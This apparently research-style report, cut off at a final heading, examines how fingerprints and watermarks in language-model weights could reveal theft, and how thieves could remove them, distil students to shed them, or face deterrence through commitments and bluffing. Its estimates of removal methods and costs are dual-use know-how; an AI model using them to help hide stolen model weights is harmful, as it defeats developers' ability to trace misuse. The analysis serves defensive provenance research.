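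A thief can more easily rearrange the units without changing what the model does, which completely defeats the basic test. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test, which first pairs up units in the two models by how they respond to the same inputs. It still worked after rearrangement and changes of architecture, and it could identify which layers of a smaller model came from a larger one. To imitate a stronger attacker, they replaced one block of weights in a model with a new block trained from scratch to do the same job, and repeated this for each of 32 layers. The test still linked the altered model to the original every time, even when they applied it to the replaced block.

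The researchers replaced only one block at a time, whereas a rich thief could replace many. The second test also has no proven error rate. Its results on 141 unrelated pairs were spread as they should be, which is good evidence that it does not raise false alarms one time in 20, but much weaker evidence that a reading of one in a trillion is accurate. Zhu and colleagues also found changes that evade HuRef, an earlier intrinsic method designed to withstand rearrangement, so someone may yet find changes that evade their method.

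*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an intrinsic fingerprint that identifies a model by the internal patterns behind its refusals. When somebody deliberately breaks the model's safety training, its similarity to the original falls to about 0.5, which is still a usable signal because unrelated model families score nearly zero. But a thief who wants a model for hacking has reason to break its safety training anyway, and would weaken this fingerprint without any extra work.

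Several methods compare the internal activity of two models as they process the same text. One of these, REEF, treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that the models are unrelated. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) corrected a bias in the measure and scored seven independently trained models against one another. Every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80. A thief accused on such evidence would not have to remove anything, because innocent models look similar too. Their own method compares how the activity changes from layer to layer. They report that it separates related from unrelated models and withstands adaptive attacks, which are designed with the method in mind.

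Most of these tests are white-box, meaning they need access to the model's internals, so a thief can avoid them by letting people query the model without releasing its weights. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) notes that even tests based on a model's internal activity usually need at least partial access. *AttnDiff* (2026) assumes that the thief can freely retrain, prune, compress or merge the model, but also that the owner has full access to the suspect model, as in a lawsuit or an audit. A thief can also train a new model on the stolen one's answers, which the tests of Zhu and colleagues would, by design, count as independent.

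### Can a mark be impossible to remove?

In theory, a developer can plant a mark that a thief cannot remove without ruining the model, as long as the thief doesn't know what the model was like before it was marked. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this. The developer adds a small random amount to each bias in the model's last layer and keeps the list of amounts secret. These biases are numbers that make each token in the vocabulary slightly more or less likely. To test a suspect file, the developer checks whether its biases are still shifted in the directions on the secret list. The developer can also test a text of about 300 tokens by checking whether the boosted tokens appear more often than expected.

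The thief knows that the original biases are near the marked ones, but not in which direction. With n tokens in the vocabulary, there are n directions to choose from, so a random step barely moves towards the right one. If the random amounts have standard deviation ε, planting the mark moves the biases a total distance of about ε√n. The proof shows that removing it requires moving the biases at least about εn/√(log n), which is roughly 60 times as far for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The proof treats distance from the original biases as lost quality.

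The result depends on the thief's ignorance. If the thief has an unmarked copy, or can guess the original biases because models of that design usually have standard ones, the protection disappears. Christ and colleagues also note that no mark can withstand a thief who knows enough to train an equally good model without the stolen one. The most capable states come closest to having that knowledge. A state whose own laboratories are slightly behind would not know the original biases exactly, but it might know more than the proof assumes a thief knows.

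The proof for text also assumes that the thief changes only the last-layer biases and that the text is varied enough. The researchers argue that a thief who succeeded by changing other weights could use the result to work out which biases to change, but they leave a formal proof to later work.

In experiments with two older open models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion weights, Christ and colleagues imitated a thief by adding random noise to the biases. Reducing detection to 50 per cent took enough noise to lower the quality score from about 60 out of 100 to zero. They acknowledge that the guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. With ε at 0.3, their limit on missed detections becomes meaningful only at about 125 distinct tokens, and most of the responses had fewer than 100. *OpenStamp* (2026), a later watermark also placed in the model's final layer, reports better resistance to further training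 than earlier methods but leaves detection with statistical guarantees to future work.

### What each kind of mark demands of the thief

| Mark | Secret prompts or key | Unmarked reference model | Computing | Quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger fingerprint, thief serves the model | Not needed | Not needed | A little extra for each answer | 0–10% in most tests |
| Trigger fingerprint, thief publishes the file | Not needed | Useful for merging | Under 1,000 training examples per attempt | Little |
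| Forensic or last-layer watermark | Makes removal easy | Makes removal easy | Unknown without either | Unknown for the forensic watermark; severe for the last-layer one |
| Per-copy mark in the order of units | Not needed | Not needed | Probably minutes | None |
| Intrinsic fingerprint in the weights | None exists | None exists | Over 37.5% of original training, if the thief only trains further | Unknown |

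Thieves differ most in their access to a reference model. An outsider who breaks into one server will probably find only the marked version. An employee may have access to earlier versions, and comparing two versions would show where the developer had made changes. The per-copy mark is the easiest to erase because it depends on an ordering that anyone can shuffle.

### The doubt that remains

A thief can test a removal method by planting known marks in the stolen model and checking whether the method erases them. Passing this test doesn't show that the developer's marks are gone, because the developer may have used a scheme the thief has never seen.

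Even a thief who knows the fingerprinting scheme can only roughly estimate how well removal has worked. Suppose the thief plants 128 practice fingerprints and none of them works after the clean-up. The thief can then be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 2.3 per cent of such fingerprints survive. If the developer planted 8,192, as many as 190 could still work. An unrelated model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching each fingerprint would match about eight, so 190 matches would be clear evidence of copying. The thief could reduce the uncertainty by practising on thousands of fingerprints.

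Using several kinds of mark makes it harder for a thief to be sure that none remain. If a developer uses five, and the thief has a 90 per cent chance of removing each one independently, the chance of removing all five is 59 per cent. The chance is higher if the same treatment tends to remove several marks at once. That is likely for trigger fingerprints that share a weakness, but less likely for a trigger fingerprint and an intrinsic one.

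The owner may also test for signs of copying that nobody planted. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests of whether a model, or even a piece of text, is independent of the owner's model. These tests rely on the owner's knowledge of its training data, so a thief who has only the weights cannot easily run them in advance. They require either a great deal of text or retraining several models.

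If a thief publishes the stolen weights, the owner also has more time to test them. The thief cannot recall every copy, so the owner can keep applying new methods to the same file for years. A thief who only serves the model can withdraw or alter it when researchers announce a new test.

### Estimated costs for two thieves

The figures below are rough estimates, since no public account describes anyone removing fingerprints from a stolen frontier model. They cover two thieves and assume that both already have the weights and enough hardware to train them. The OC3 thief is a criminal group that wants to stop trigger fingerprints from working. The OC5 thief is a leading state that wants to publish the model and tries to defeat white-box tests as well as trigger fingerprints.

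The computing estimate for OC3 assumes that each attempt to remove the mark uses 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens. A hundred attempts would use 100 million tokens, about 0.001 per cent of the 7 trillion used to train Qwen2. The upper figure allows for repairs. For OC5, the low end of the range covers targeted changes, and the high end covers more additional training than the fingerprint in Llemma survived. The dollar figures are these shares of the $78 million cost of training GPT-4.

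| Estimate | OC3 thief | OC5 thief |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, as a share of original training | 0.001–0.1% | 1–50% |
| Computing cost | About $800–$80,000 | About $800,000–$39 million |
| Staff time | 2–5 people for 1–3 months | 20–50 people for 6–12 months |
| Quality lost | 0–10% | 0–5% after repairs, but unknown if it replaces many layers |
| Remaining doubt | Moderate if it serves the model; high if it publishes the file, because intrinsic fingerprints probably remain | Low for familiar trigger fingerprints; moderate for intrinsic fingerprints, unknown schemes and future tests |

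Both estimates fit within the budgets RAND assigns to these attackers, up to $1 million for OC3 and $1 billion for OC5. An OC3 insider might pay less than the criminal group by taking an earlier version of the model that has no trigger fingerprints yet.

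## Training a new model from the stolen one

A thief with enough computing power can keep the stolen model on a closed network permanently and use it to train another model, called the student. The thief collects questions, records the stolen model's answers, trains the student on them, and serves or publishes only the student. Companies routinely use this method, called distillation, to make cheaper versions of their own models. The owner of the stolen weights can then test only the student, and most fingerprints do not transfer to it.

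### What the weights add to a paid account

Anyone with an account can distil a commercial model (the teacher) by paying for its answers and training a new model (the student) on them. Having the weights makes this easier and gives the thief more to train on. A service usually returns only the text, whereas a thief who runs the model can record the probability of every possible token at every step. If the teacher rates one word 60 per cent likely and another 35 per cent, each text sample contains only the word that was picked, so the student needs many samples to learn the split. A thief with the weights can train the student on both probabilities directly, and can also use the teacher to score the student's own attempts word by word.

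A thief who has the weights can also see the long reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) notes that many closed models do not show this reasoning to customers. Other ways to get similar training data reduce the thief's advantage, though. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) report in *Watermark Basins* that researchers have extracted hidden reasoning from commercial services at scale, and that others have expanded answers and short summaries into synthetic reasoning that is nearly as useful for training.

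Secrecy may matter more to a state. A thief who distills from a stolen copy faces no usage limits and leaves no account records. Developers detect distillation mainly from the details of customers' requests and the internet addresses they come from, as Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*. A thief with the file sends the developer no requests, so the first sign of the distillation would be the new model itself.

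### Which marks reach the student

The student model has its own weights, so nothing that exists only in the teacher's weights can pass to it. Parameter watermarks, per-copy marks and the intrinsic fingerprints that owners read from the weight file therefore don't carry over.

A trigger fingerprint can reach the new model only through the training text, and the thief has no reason to put the secret prompts there. A fingerprint tied to a whole subject is more likely to carry over. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tests one that appears in answers to school mathematics questions. When none of the 1,000 training questions were about school mathematics, the new model showed the fingerprint in none of 100 tests. With 50 such questions, it showed the fingerprint in 57 tests, well above the 22 needed to claim ownership, and with 800 it did so in 93. A thief that wants the new model to be good at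 the subjects that matter can hardly avoid them all in training.

Some evidence also suggests that a student can inherit a fingerprint without seeing anything related to the secret prompts. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026), a Llama 2 model learned from a Mistral model's answers to ordinary questions, and evidence of the fingerprint emerged as the student picked up more of the teacher's general behaviour. Fingerprints that rely on such behaviour may transfer to a student when memorised answers would not, but the evidence comes from one small experiment.

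### Watermarked text as training data

The best-studied trace comes from text watermarks. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint version of the pattern, an effect they call radioactivity. They had a Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 instructions with answers. For each new token, the watermarking software used a secret key and the previous two tokens to choose a quarter of the vocabulary, then made those tokens more likely. The researchers trained an older Llama model on mixtures of watermarked and unmarked examples and checked whether it had learned the same preferences.

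The inherited pattern is too weak to detect in a page of text, so the test uses far more. Over 225,000 independent tokens, an unrelated model would choose a favoured token 25 per cent of the time, give or take about 0.09 percentage points. A rate of 25.4 per cent would therefore put the probability of a false alarm at one in 100,000. Sander and colleagues reached that level when 5 per cent of the training data carried the watermark and they could see the student's token probabilities. When they could see only its answers, they needed about 10 per cent. A second round of training on human-written conversations raised the false-alarm probability from about 10⁻¹⁵ to about 10⁻⁸, which weakened the evidence but did not erase it.

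Radioactivity of this kind can expose a customer who misuses a service, but it would not expose a thief who runs the weights without the developer's software, which adds the watermark.

A watermark trained or written into the weights would appear in the private teacher's text too. The last-layer watermark of Christ and colleagues would probably pass to a student trained on that text, because it favours the same tokens in every context, and students learn fixed preferences far more readily than ones that depend on the preceding words. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found an overwhelming signal in students when the watermark favoured a fixed list of tokens, but no detectable signal, even in a million tokens, when the pattern depended on the previous three tokens. None of these experiments tested the last-layer watermark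 itself.

### How well thieves can get rid of the trace

Pan and colleagues tried to distil a watermarked model without passing on its watermark. They used 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from a Chinese model with 9 billion weights to train two smaller Llama students, and tested two watermarking schemes, including Google's SynthID-Text. Two of their methods rewrite the training text before the student is trained on it. A third leaves the text unchanged and counteracts the watermark as the student generates its output.

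General rewriting often left a detectable trace. Rewriting aimed at the watermark removed it in every setting but cut the larger student's score on a conversation benchmark by 26 to 51 per cent. Counteracting the pattern took 3.6 hours of preparation on eight graphics processors, compared with 37 hours for targeted rewriting, and changed the same student's benchmark scores by between −5 and +8 per cent. Pan and colleagues conclude that both targeted methods thoroughly eliminate the inherited watermark.

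For the cheaper method, that conclusion may depend on how much text the owner collects. With one of the watermarks, the probability that the remaining pattern was due to chance fell from 8 per cent at 1,000 tokens to 2.7 per cent at 2,000 and 1.2 per cent at 3,000, which is consistent with a weak remaining signal. If the trend continued, the probability would fall below one in a billion at 30,000 tokens. Sander and colleagues scored several hundred thousand tokens. The method also works only while the thief controls the student's output. If the student were published, its weights would still contain the pattern.

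A thief may not need either method, because training on text from several teachers also makes watermarks harder to detect. When Pan and colleagues trained a student on equal amounts of text from two teachers with exactly opposite watermarks, they could detect neither watermark. With randomly chosen watermarks, detection grew harder as they added teachers, while the student's performance stayed about the same. A thief could similarly mix the stolen model's answers with text from open models.

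### Marks built to survive distillation

Two newer approaches try to strengthen the trace or to detect weaker ones. The first, from *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026), runs a small stand-in for the unknown student and pushes hardest where a student would learn most, whereas ordinary schemes push every favoured token equally hard. If the stand-in gives a token probability q and the favoured tokens a combined probability L, the push is q(1 − L) for a favoured token and −qL for any other. With L at 0.4, a favoured token with a probability of 30 per cent gets a push of 0.18, while one at 0.1 per cent gets 0.0006, because a student would rarely write it.

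The method worked on mathematics, conversation and code, including with students whose design differed from the stand-in's, and an owner needs only the student's answers to run the test. The gain is modest: at one level of teacher accuracy on school mathematics, the method lowered the false-alarm probability from 0.09 to 0.01, which would be weak evidence for accusing a company, let alone a government. A stronger push gives stronger evidence but makes the teacher's answers worse, and the trace weakens as the share of unmarked text in the training data grows.

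Chang and colleagues instead improve the detector. The owner sends the suspect about 1,900 questions and feeds the answers to a small unmarked model, called a probe. For each answer, the owner calculates how the probe's weights would change to make that answer more likely. The owner does the same with text that the teacher wrote under the real watermark key and under 999 decoy keys, then subtracts the changes common to ordinary models. If the suspect learned from the real watermark, the changes for its answers should resemble those for the real key more than those for any decoy. For an unrelated model, the real key would rank first only once in 1,000 tries.

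They tested 1,200 student models of 24 designs, with at most 8.2 billion weights each. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, their method detected 79 per cent of students trained on the simplest version of the watermark and 45 per cent of those trained on the version that depends on the most preceding text. The test by Sander and colleagues detected 29 per cent and 1.3 per cent, respectively. With the simplest version, most of the students that their method missed had failed to learn the task, so they would have been of little use to a thief. With the other version, it also missed many capable students.

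The conditions of the test also favoured the owner. All the students had learned mathematics, and the owner knew to ask about it. When the owner asked the same students about code or general conversation, the results were close to chance. Detection of the most complex version of the watermark also fell to chance when a tenth or less of the training text carried it. Further training on general reasoning examples hid even the simplest version. At a looser false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the share of students detected fell from 100 to 3 per cent, while their mathematics scores rose by almost five points. A test with access to the weights still detected 92 per cent of them, but it used the thief's own training texts, which a real owner would rarely have.

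Both methods also rely on the developer's software to add the pattern, so they are much more useful against dishonest customers than against thieves.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) described another way a trait can pass from a teacher model to a student, which they named subliminal learning. In an example recounted in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a teacher told to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained only on those numbers sometimes comes to love them too. If any trait could pass this way, a developer could give its model a harmless quirk and look for it in students, whatever text the thief had used to train them.

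However, the teacher and student in such experiments start out as the same model. The usual explanations involve tokens linked inside the model, so that changing one token's probability also changes another's, and these links differ in a model with a different origin. If a thief trains a student from its own base model or another company's open model, the student would therefore probably not inherit the quirk.

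Even when the two models share a starting point, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it appeared only under some settings of LoRA, a form of training that uses less compute because it adjusts a small add-on instead of all the weights. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the student's instructions. In one test, a student trained to continue numbers mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when its instructions matched those used in training and in 13 per cent when it had none, compared with 9 per cent before training. A developer could not rely on such a mark, because a routine change of instructions can suppress it.

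### Traces that nobody planted

A student also picks up its teacher's ordinary habits, whether the teacher runs on the developer's servers or the thief's. Rawat and colleagues take answers from several candidate teachers and measure how much more probability the student assigns to them than an earlier version of the same model did. This comparison adjusts for text that any model can easily predict. Their method identified the right teacher from ten candidates for all 19 students they had trained themselves and for seven public models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

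This is the most promising trace for a stolen teacher, but it requires the student's output probabilities and a suitable earlier version of the student. An investigator has both if the thief publishes a student built on a known open model, but may have neither if the thief only sells access to the student and keeps its base model secret. For the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy also fell to zero when the researchers used only the teacher's final answers, without its reasoning. The owner of a stolen model has an advantage over an outside investigator here because it can generate the hidden reasoning itself.

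Naming the most likely teacher is easier than deciding whether any candidate taught the student. The stricter test confirmed the true teacher for only 13 of the 19 students. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list and set the threshold without it, the test wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases. Modern models also learn from one another so often that a student may resemble a model that did not teach it.

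### What distillation costs the thief

None of these experiments distils a frontier model, so the cost estimate below is rough. It uses RAND's figure of half a cent per thousand tokens to run the teacher. For training the student, it divides GPT-4's reported $78 million training cost by the 7 trillion tokens used to train Qwen2, which gives about $11 per million tokens. The times assume hardware that produces a million tokens a second.

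| Text from the teacher | Time to write it | Writing it | Training on it | Cheapest RAND class that could afford it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | 3 hours | $50,000 | $110,000 | OC3 |
| 100 billion tokens | 28 hours | $500,000 | $1.1 million | OC4 |
| 10 trillion tokens | 4 months | $50 million | $110 million | OC5 |

In the first two rows, the thief improves a base model it already has, while in the last it trains a student from scratch entirely on the teacher's text. The last option costs more than training GPT-4 did, so it makes little sense unless the stolen model is much better than anything the thief could train from public text. Most thieves would start from an existing base model. The estimate leaves out staff and failed attempts, which might cost more than the computing in the first row.

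The thief also loses quality by training a new model. A student is often smaller than its teacher, and a better teacher does not always produce a better student. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) cites evidence that small models can struggle to learn from the reasoning of much stronger ones. A state laboratory with a large, recent base model would lose less than a criminal group with a small one, but it is unclear how much less at the frontier. The thief can still use the original in private, so the loss affects only what it makes public.

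### Where tests of lineage stop

If a thief can accept a weaker model, distilling the stolen model is a far cheaper and more reliable way to defeat lineage tests than training it further. Further training starts from the stolen weights, and traces of them remain. Llemma still had traces of Llama 2 after extra training that would cost about $29 million at GPT-4's prices. A student built on the thief's own base contains no stolen weights, and the computing for it costs about $160,000 (first row of the table).

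A thief might try to reduce the training needed by copying a few layers of the stolen model into the student. If the thief then published the student, the second test of Zhu and colleagues could detect those layers. Tests of this kind can't link the student to the stolen model if none of that model's weights carry over. If the thief used somebody else's open model as the base, the tests would correctly link the student to that model, but not to the stolen one.

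The owner needs the student's weights to see any of this. If the thief only lets people query a model, its answers may resemble the stolen model's either because it learned from them or because it is a disguised copy of the stolen model.

### Why a trace does not prove that weights were stolen

A trace of distillation shows that a model was trained on a teacher model's output, but not where the teacher was running, and someone could have bought the same output through an ordinary account. Pan and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid training competing models on their output. Breaking those terms is a different offence from stealing the weights, and far more people can commit it.

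If an investigator thinks a rival is 20 times as likely to have bought the model's answers as to have stolen its weights, and either route would leave the trace equally often, finding the trace leaves the odds at 20 to 1. Such odds are plausible because US agencies have publicly accused several Chinese companies of distillation through paid services. A watermark that only the service adds would further lower the probability of theft, since a stolen copy run privately would not have produced it.

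The student's developer may not have known where the text came from. Sander and colleagues mention crowd workers who use ChatGPT for tasks they are paid to do themselves. A student can also learn a great deal from a model's recorded work without anyone needing that model's weights. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) examined a coding model trained on the recorded steps of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and found that the coding model had inherited Claude's full range of actions.

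Signs of the teacher's hidden reasoning in the student would be more suspicious, because the service does not show that reasoning to customers. But others have extracted such reasoning without the weights, so the owner would have to rule that out. The owner's case is again strongest if the teacher is unreleased, though an employee or early tester could have copied transcripts instead of the weights. The owner would also have to show that the student learned from the unreleased model and not from an older model on sale, which may be hard if those two models write alike.

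## Deterring with a mark that must be kept secret

A developer that tells no one about its marks may recognise a stolen copy later, but the marks won't deter theft. If it announces that marks exist without giving details, thieves may not believe it, and the details that would convince them could also help them remove the marks.

Armed forces face the same dilemma with capabilities that an enemy can defeat once it understands them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes one from the 1960s, when the United States could track Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret because the Soviets might have made the submarines quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviets responded, and the United States needed years to recover part of the ability. The paper's title refers to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union secretly builds a machine that will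 destroy all life on Earth after a nuclear attack. That machine didn't depend on secrecy, since it would have worked just as well if everyone had known about it.

### What has to stay secret

Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Enemies can learn how a system works by bribing staff or capturing equipment, and replacing a key is much easier than replacing the system. For a mark, the key is the list of secret prompts and answers, or the record of which weights the developer changed and how. If a mark meets this principle, the developer can safely publish that it uses marks, how they work, and the results of tests on other models.

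| Mark | What the developer must hide | Does it survive a thief who knows the method? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger fingerprint | Prompts and answers | Usually not |
| Forensic watermark | Positions in the weights | Nobody has tested deliberate removal |
| Last-layer watermark | The list of added amounts, and the original biases | Yes in theory, with weaker guarantees in practice |
| Per-copy mark in the order of units | Nothing that would help | No, because anyone can shuffle the units |
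| Intrinsic fingerprint in the weights | Nothing | Yes, in the tests so far |

Designers of trigger fingerprints often accept the rule. In *Hey, That's My Model!*, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024) assume that the thief fully understands the algorithm behind their scheme, Chain & Hash. Nasery and colleagues made the same assumption in their attack study and defeated most of the schemes they tested, including Chain & Hash. A developer that uses one of the defeated schemes is relying on thieves not knowing which scheme it chose, contrary to the rule.

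Intrinsic fingerprints largely avoid the dilemma because they have no secret key, so the developer can tell everyone how the test works. However, testing for the best-tested of these fingerprints still requires the weight file.

The rule relies on people being able to replace a key once it leaks. An army can encrypt its next message with a new key, but a developer cannot change the mark in a copy that a thief already has. The developer can only use new keys in later models.

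### Tests use up secret prompts

When a developer sends secret prompts to a suspect's service, the suspect can log them and block them afterwards. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery and colleagues therefore assume, as a worst case, that a fingerprint becomes public and useless after one test. They fit 24,576 fingerprints into one model largely for this reason.

In an experiment with six fingerprinted models and 14 others, they found that ten prompts per test were enough for a good balance between missed copies and false alarms. At that rate, 24,576 prompts would last for 2,457 tests. A developer that checked 50 suspicious services every month would run out after about four years, or in just over 11 months if it checked them every week.

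A test needs more prompts if the suspect's service interferes with the answers. Russinovich and colleagues found that the fingerprints designed by Nasery and colleagues worked less than 10 per cent of the time when the model was instructed, for example, to talk like a pirate. An optional setting raised the success rate to about 90 per cent, but the model then followed its instructions less reliably. If only one prompt in ten works, the developer needs 50 prompts to expect five matches, and the stock of prompts lasts for 491 tests.

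Convincing a sceptical outsider takes even more prompts. Suppose half the fingerprints work, and the developer relies only on its secret draw among three candidate answers. By Nasery and colleagues' formula, about 250 prompts would keep the risk of a false alarm below one in a million. At 250 prompts per test, the stock would allow only 98 tests. A developer could use ten prompts at a time for routine checks and set aside 2,500 for ten formal proofs.

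These figures may be too pessimistic in one respect. A service that handles millions of questions a day can store them all without knowing which ones are tests, provided the secret prompts look ordinary and come from an ordinary account. The suspect learns which ones were tests when the developer reveals the prompts in an accusation, but an unrelated service may still not know them.

A developer can test published weights on its own computers, so testing uses up no fingerprints until the developer has to prove a match to somebody else. Even a huge stock of fingerprints does not help if one attack disables them all.

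### Proving the age of a key

Anyone can question a model until it gives odd answers and then claim to have planted them. The developer therefore has to show that it chose its secret prompts before it saw the suspect model, which it can do with a sealed commitment.

Before release, the developer adds a long random number to its key and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. It publishes the code with a reliable date but keeps the key and the number secret. Nobody can work out the key from the code, and the random number stops people from checking guesses. After a theft, the developer reveals the key and the number, and anyone can check that they produce the published code. The developer could not have changed the key after publishing the code, because finding a different key and number that produce the same code is practically impossible.

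The idea is older than most language-model fingerprints. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) proposes verifying a mark against a commitment to the planted prompts and answers. It commits to each one separately, so an owner could in principle open ten commitments and keep the rest sealed. *DAWN* (2019) adds a public bulletin board with dated entries, and in a dispute treats the model with the earliest commitment as the original.

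Chain & Hash uses a hash for another purpose, to stop the owner from choosing convenient answers. The owner writes ten questions and a list of 256 possible answers, such as "Sure" and "Absolutely". A hash of each question together with both full lists selects its answer, so changing any question changes the answers to all of them. To prove ownership, the owner reveals the lists and the hash function, and the suspect model has to give at least two of the ten selected answers. If an unmarked model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving each one, a false match happens about 4.5 times in 100,000.

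The hash protects less against a dishonest owner than against chance matches. Suppose a forger finds ten questions that a suspect model already answers with phrases on the list. Each time the forger reorders the questions, the hash selects ten new answers, and the chance that at least two of them match the model's is about 1 in 1,500. A computer can try that many orders in less than a second. A judge might notice that unrelated models give the same answers, but a dated commitment is a better safeguard, because the forger would have to choose the lists before seeing the suspect model.

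A dated commitment also lets a developer establish a date for a model without publishing it. Russinovich and colleagues settle disputes in favour of whoever can show a fingerprint in the earliest publicly available version. Without a dated commitment, that rule could favour a thief who publishes a stolen model that its developer had kept private.

However, the date does not prove that the accuser is honest. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) played a malicious accuser who makes a valid commitment before the suspect model exists. They prepared sets of adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer, that would probably cause the same mistakes in models they had never seen. Their false claims succeeded against every scheme they tested, including a claim on the model behind Amazon's commercial image-recognition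 service. A judge should therefore also try the secret prompts on unrelated models. The experiments used image classifiers, so they don't show how easily someone could make such a false claim about a language model.

A useful commitment covers more than the prompts. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025), a paper on models that process networks of linked items, recommends sealing the key, the mark's location in the model, the method of reading it, the number of matches required, the method of estimating false alarms, and a hash of the original model. Otherwise, the developer could loosen the test after seeing the result. The paper also recommends that an auditor treat a failed test as a lack of support for the claim, not as proof that the suspect is innocent.

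### When revealing a mark is worth it

*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2019) argues that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if it can be duplicated and if the adversary may struggle to counter it. It also argues that a long peacetime rivalry can make revealing such capabilities worthwhile, whereas most earlier research offered little reason to do so. It supports this with the history of American efforts to track Soviet submarines.

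The earlier essay by Green and Long gives an example of each choice. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence radio traffic. Other methods could provide similar intelligence, and changing the Soviet system would have been slow and expensive. In the same period, the United States allegedly kept quiet about CANOPY WING, a programme for disrupting Soviet military command, because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily.

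By this reasoning, a developer should be most open about intrinsic fingerprints, which are hard to counter even when a thief understands them. It has the strongest reason to keep secret a per-copy mark encoded in the order of a model's units, because a thief who knows about the mark can erase it in minutes. Trigger fingerprints are in between. Known attacks stop most of them, but a developer whose scheme is exposed can plant another kind in its next model.

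Holmes (2020), reviewing the article for H-Diplo, recalls Henry Kissinger's description of deterrence as the product of capability, will and the opponent's belief in both, so there is no deterrence without belief. Multiplying probabilities in a similar way gives a rough test of whether to reveal a mark. Suppose a thief thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a secret mark exists, and a 90 per cent chance that it would survive if it does, because the thief would not know how to remove it. The thief then sees an 18 per cent chance of carrying a working mark. If the developer proves that the mark exists, and this lowers its chance of survival to 30 per cent, the thief's estimate rises to 30 per cent and deterrence improves. If the chance of survival falls to 10 per cent instead, revealing the mark weakens deterrence.

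In both cases, the developer becomes less likely to catch a thief who steals the model anyway. A developer that mainly wants to detect theft should therefore reveal less than one that mainly wants to prevent it.

Holmes also notes that states can reveal what a weapon can do while hiding the technical details. Green and Long describe how the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked but apparently fed it false information about how. A developer could do something similar without deception by planting marks in a less valuable model, publishing the weights, and inviting outsiders to remove the marks. Thieves could see how well the method held up without learning the secret prompts for the more valuable model, though success on a small model would be weaker evidence about a very large one.

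### Doubt as a deterrent

Even weak marks could deter theft if they leave a thief in lasting doubt about whether a copy is free of them. Partial disclosure may also make the thief waste effort. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken considers revealing capabilities so that rivals spend money on countermeasures without fully understanding what they face. A thief might similarly spend months trying to remove marks that do not exist.

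A careful thief who is unsure whether publishing a stolen model would expose the theft can keep the model private. Suppose private use is worth $100 million to a state, and publishing the model would bring another $20 million. If the state believes that publishing carries a 10 per cent chance of a $300 million penalty, the expected loss from publishing is $30 million, so it would steal the model but not publish it. Even if spies or defectors created a 1 per cent chance of the same penalty in private use, the expected loss would be only $3 million.

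Doubt is better at deterring a thief who needs customers. Under the same assumptions, a criminal group that expected to earn $20 million by selling access to the model, and could not profit from using it privately, would lose more than it gained. It would have no reason to steal the model unless it had a safer way to make money from it, such as extortion.

Keeping a state from publishing a stolen model is still useful, because the state then cannot openly sell access and strangers cannot download a model that might be dangerous. But the state may instead publish a model trained on the stolen model's answers, and most marks would not reveal that connection.

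Thieves' doubt also depends on what they believe, which may not match the evidence. A thief who reads that researchers defeated most published trigger fingerprints may become overconfident and forget about intrinsic ones, while another may abandon a theft because of a rumour.

### Bluffing

A developer could claim to have planted marks without planting any. The false claim would take almost no effort and would deter any thief who believed it. A thief who checked the weights and found no mark could not be sure that the claim was false.

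Outsiders often find it hard to judge a capability they cannot test. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Soviet warships, which carried their missiles and guns in full view, with American ships that looked less impressive but had better technology. The Soviet navy could appear stronger even though it would probably have lost a battle.

But Green and Long expect adversaries to disbelieve an unsupported claim about a secret capability, and adversaries would have more reason to doubt such claims if some developers bluffed. If thieves thought that half of all such claims were false, every honest developer's warning would be half as credible. A bluff also fails if an employee reveals it or an intruder finds no record of any marks. Bluffing is least necessary for white-box tests, because every trained model has intrinsic features that its developer can truthfully say it knows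 how to check.

A developer could bluff by sealing a list of random words, so a sealed commitment does not by itself prove that a model is marked. An independent auditor could check the marks in private and announce the result, but would be one more person who might leak them. The developer could also open the commitment for an old model that is no longer worth stealing. Anyone who could still query that model could check that it gives the listed answers, and the commitment's date would prove that the developer was already planting marks then. This would be good evidence that the developer habitually marks its models, though not proof that the latest one is marked. It would also show thieves the kind of prompts the developer uses, so the developer should choose the next ones by a fresh random draw.

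Holmes warns that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly because nobody has used it under realistic conditions. Similarly, a developer that never tests its marks on altered copies of its model may unknowingly be making a threat it can't carry out.

### If the thief takes the keys too
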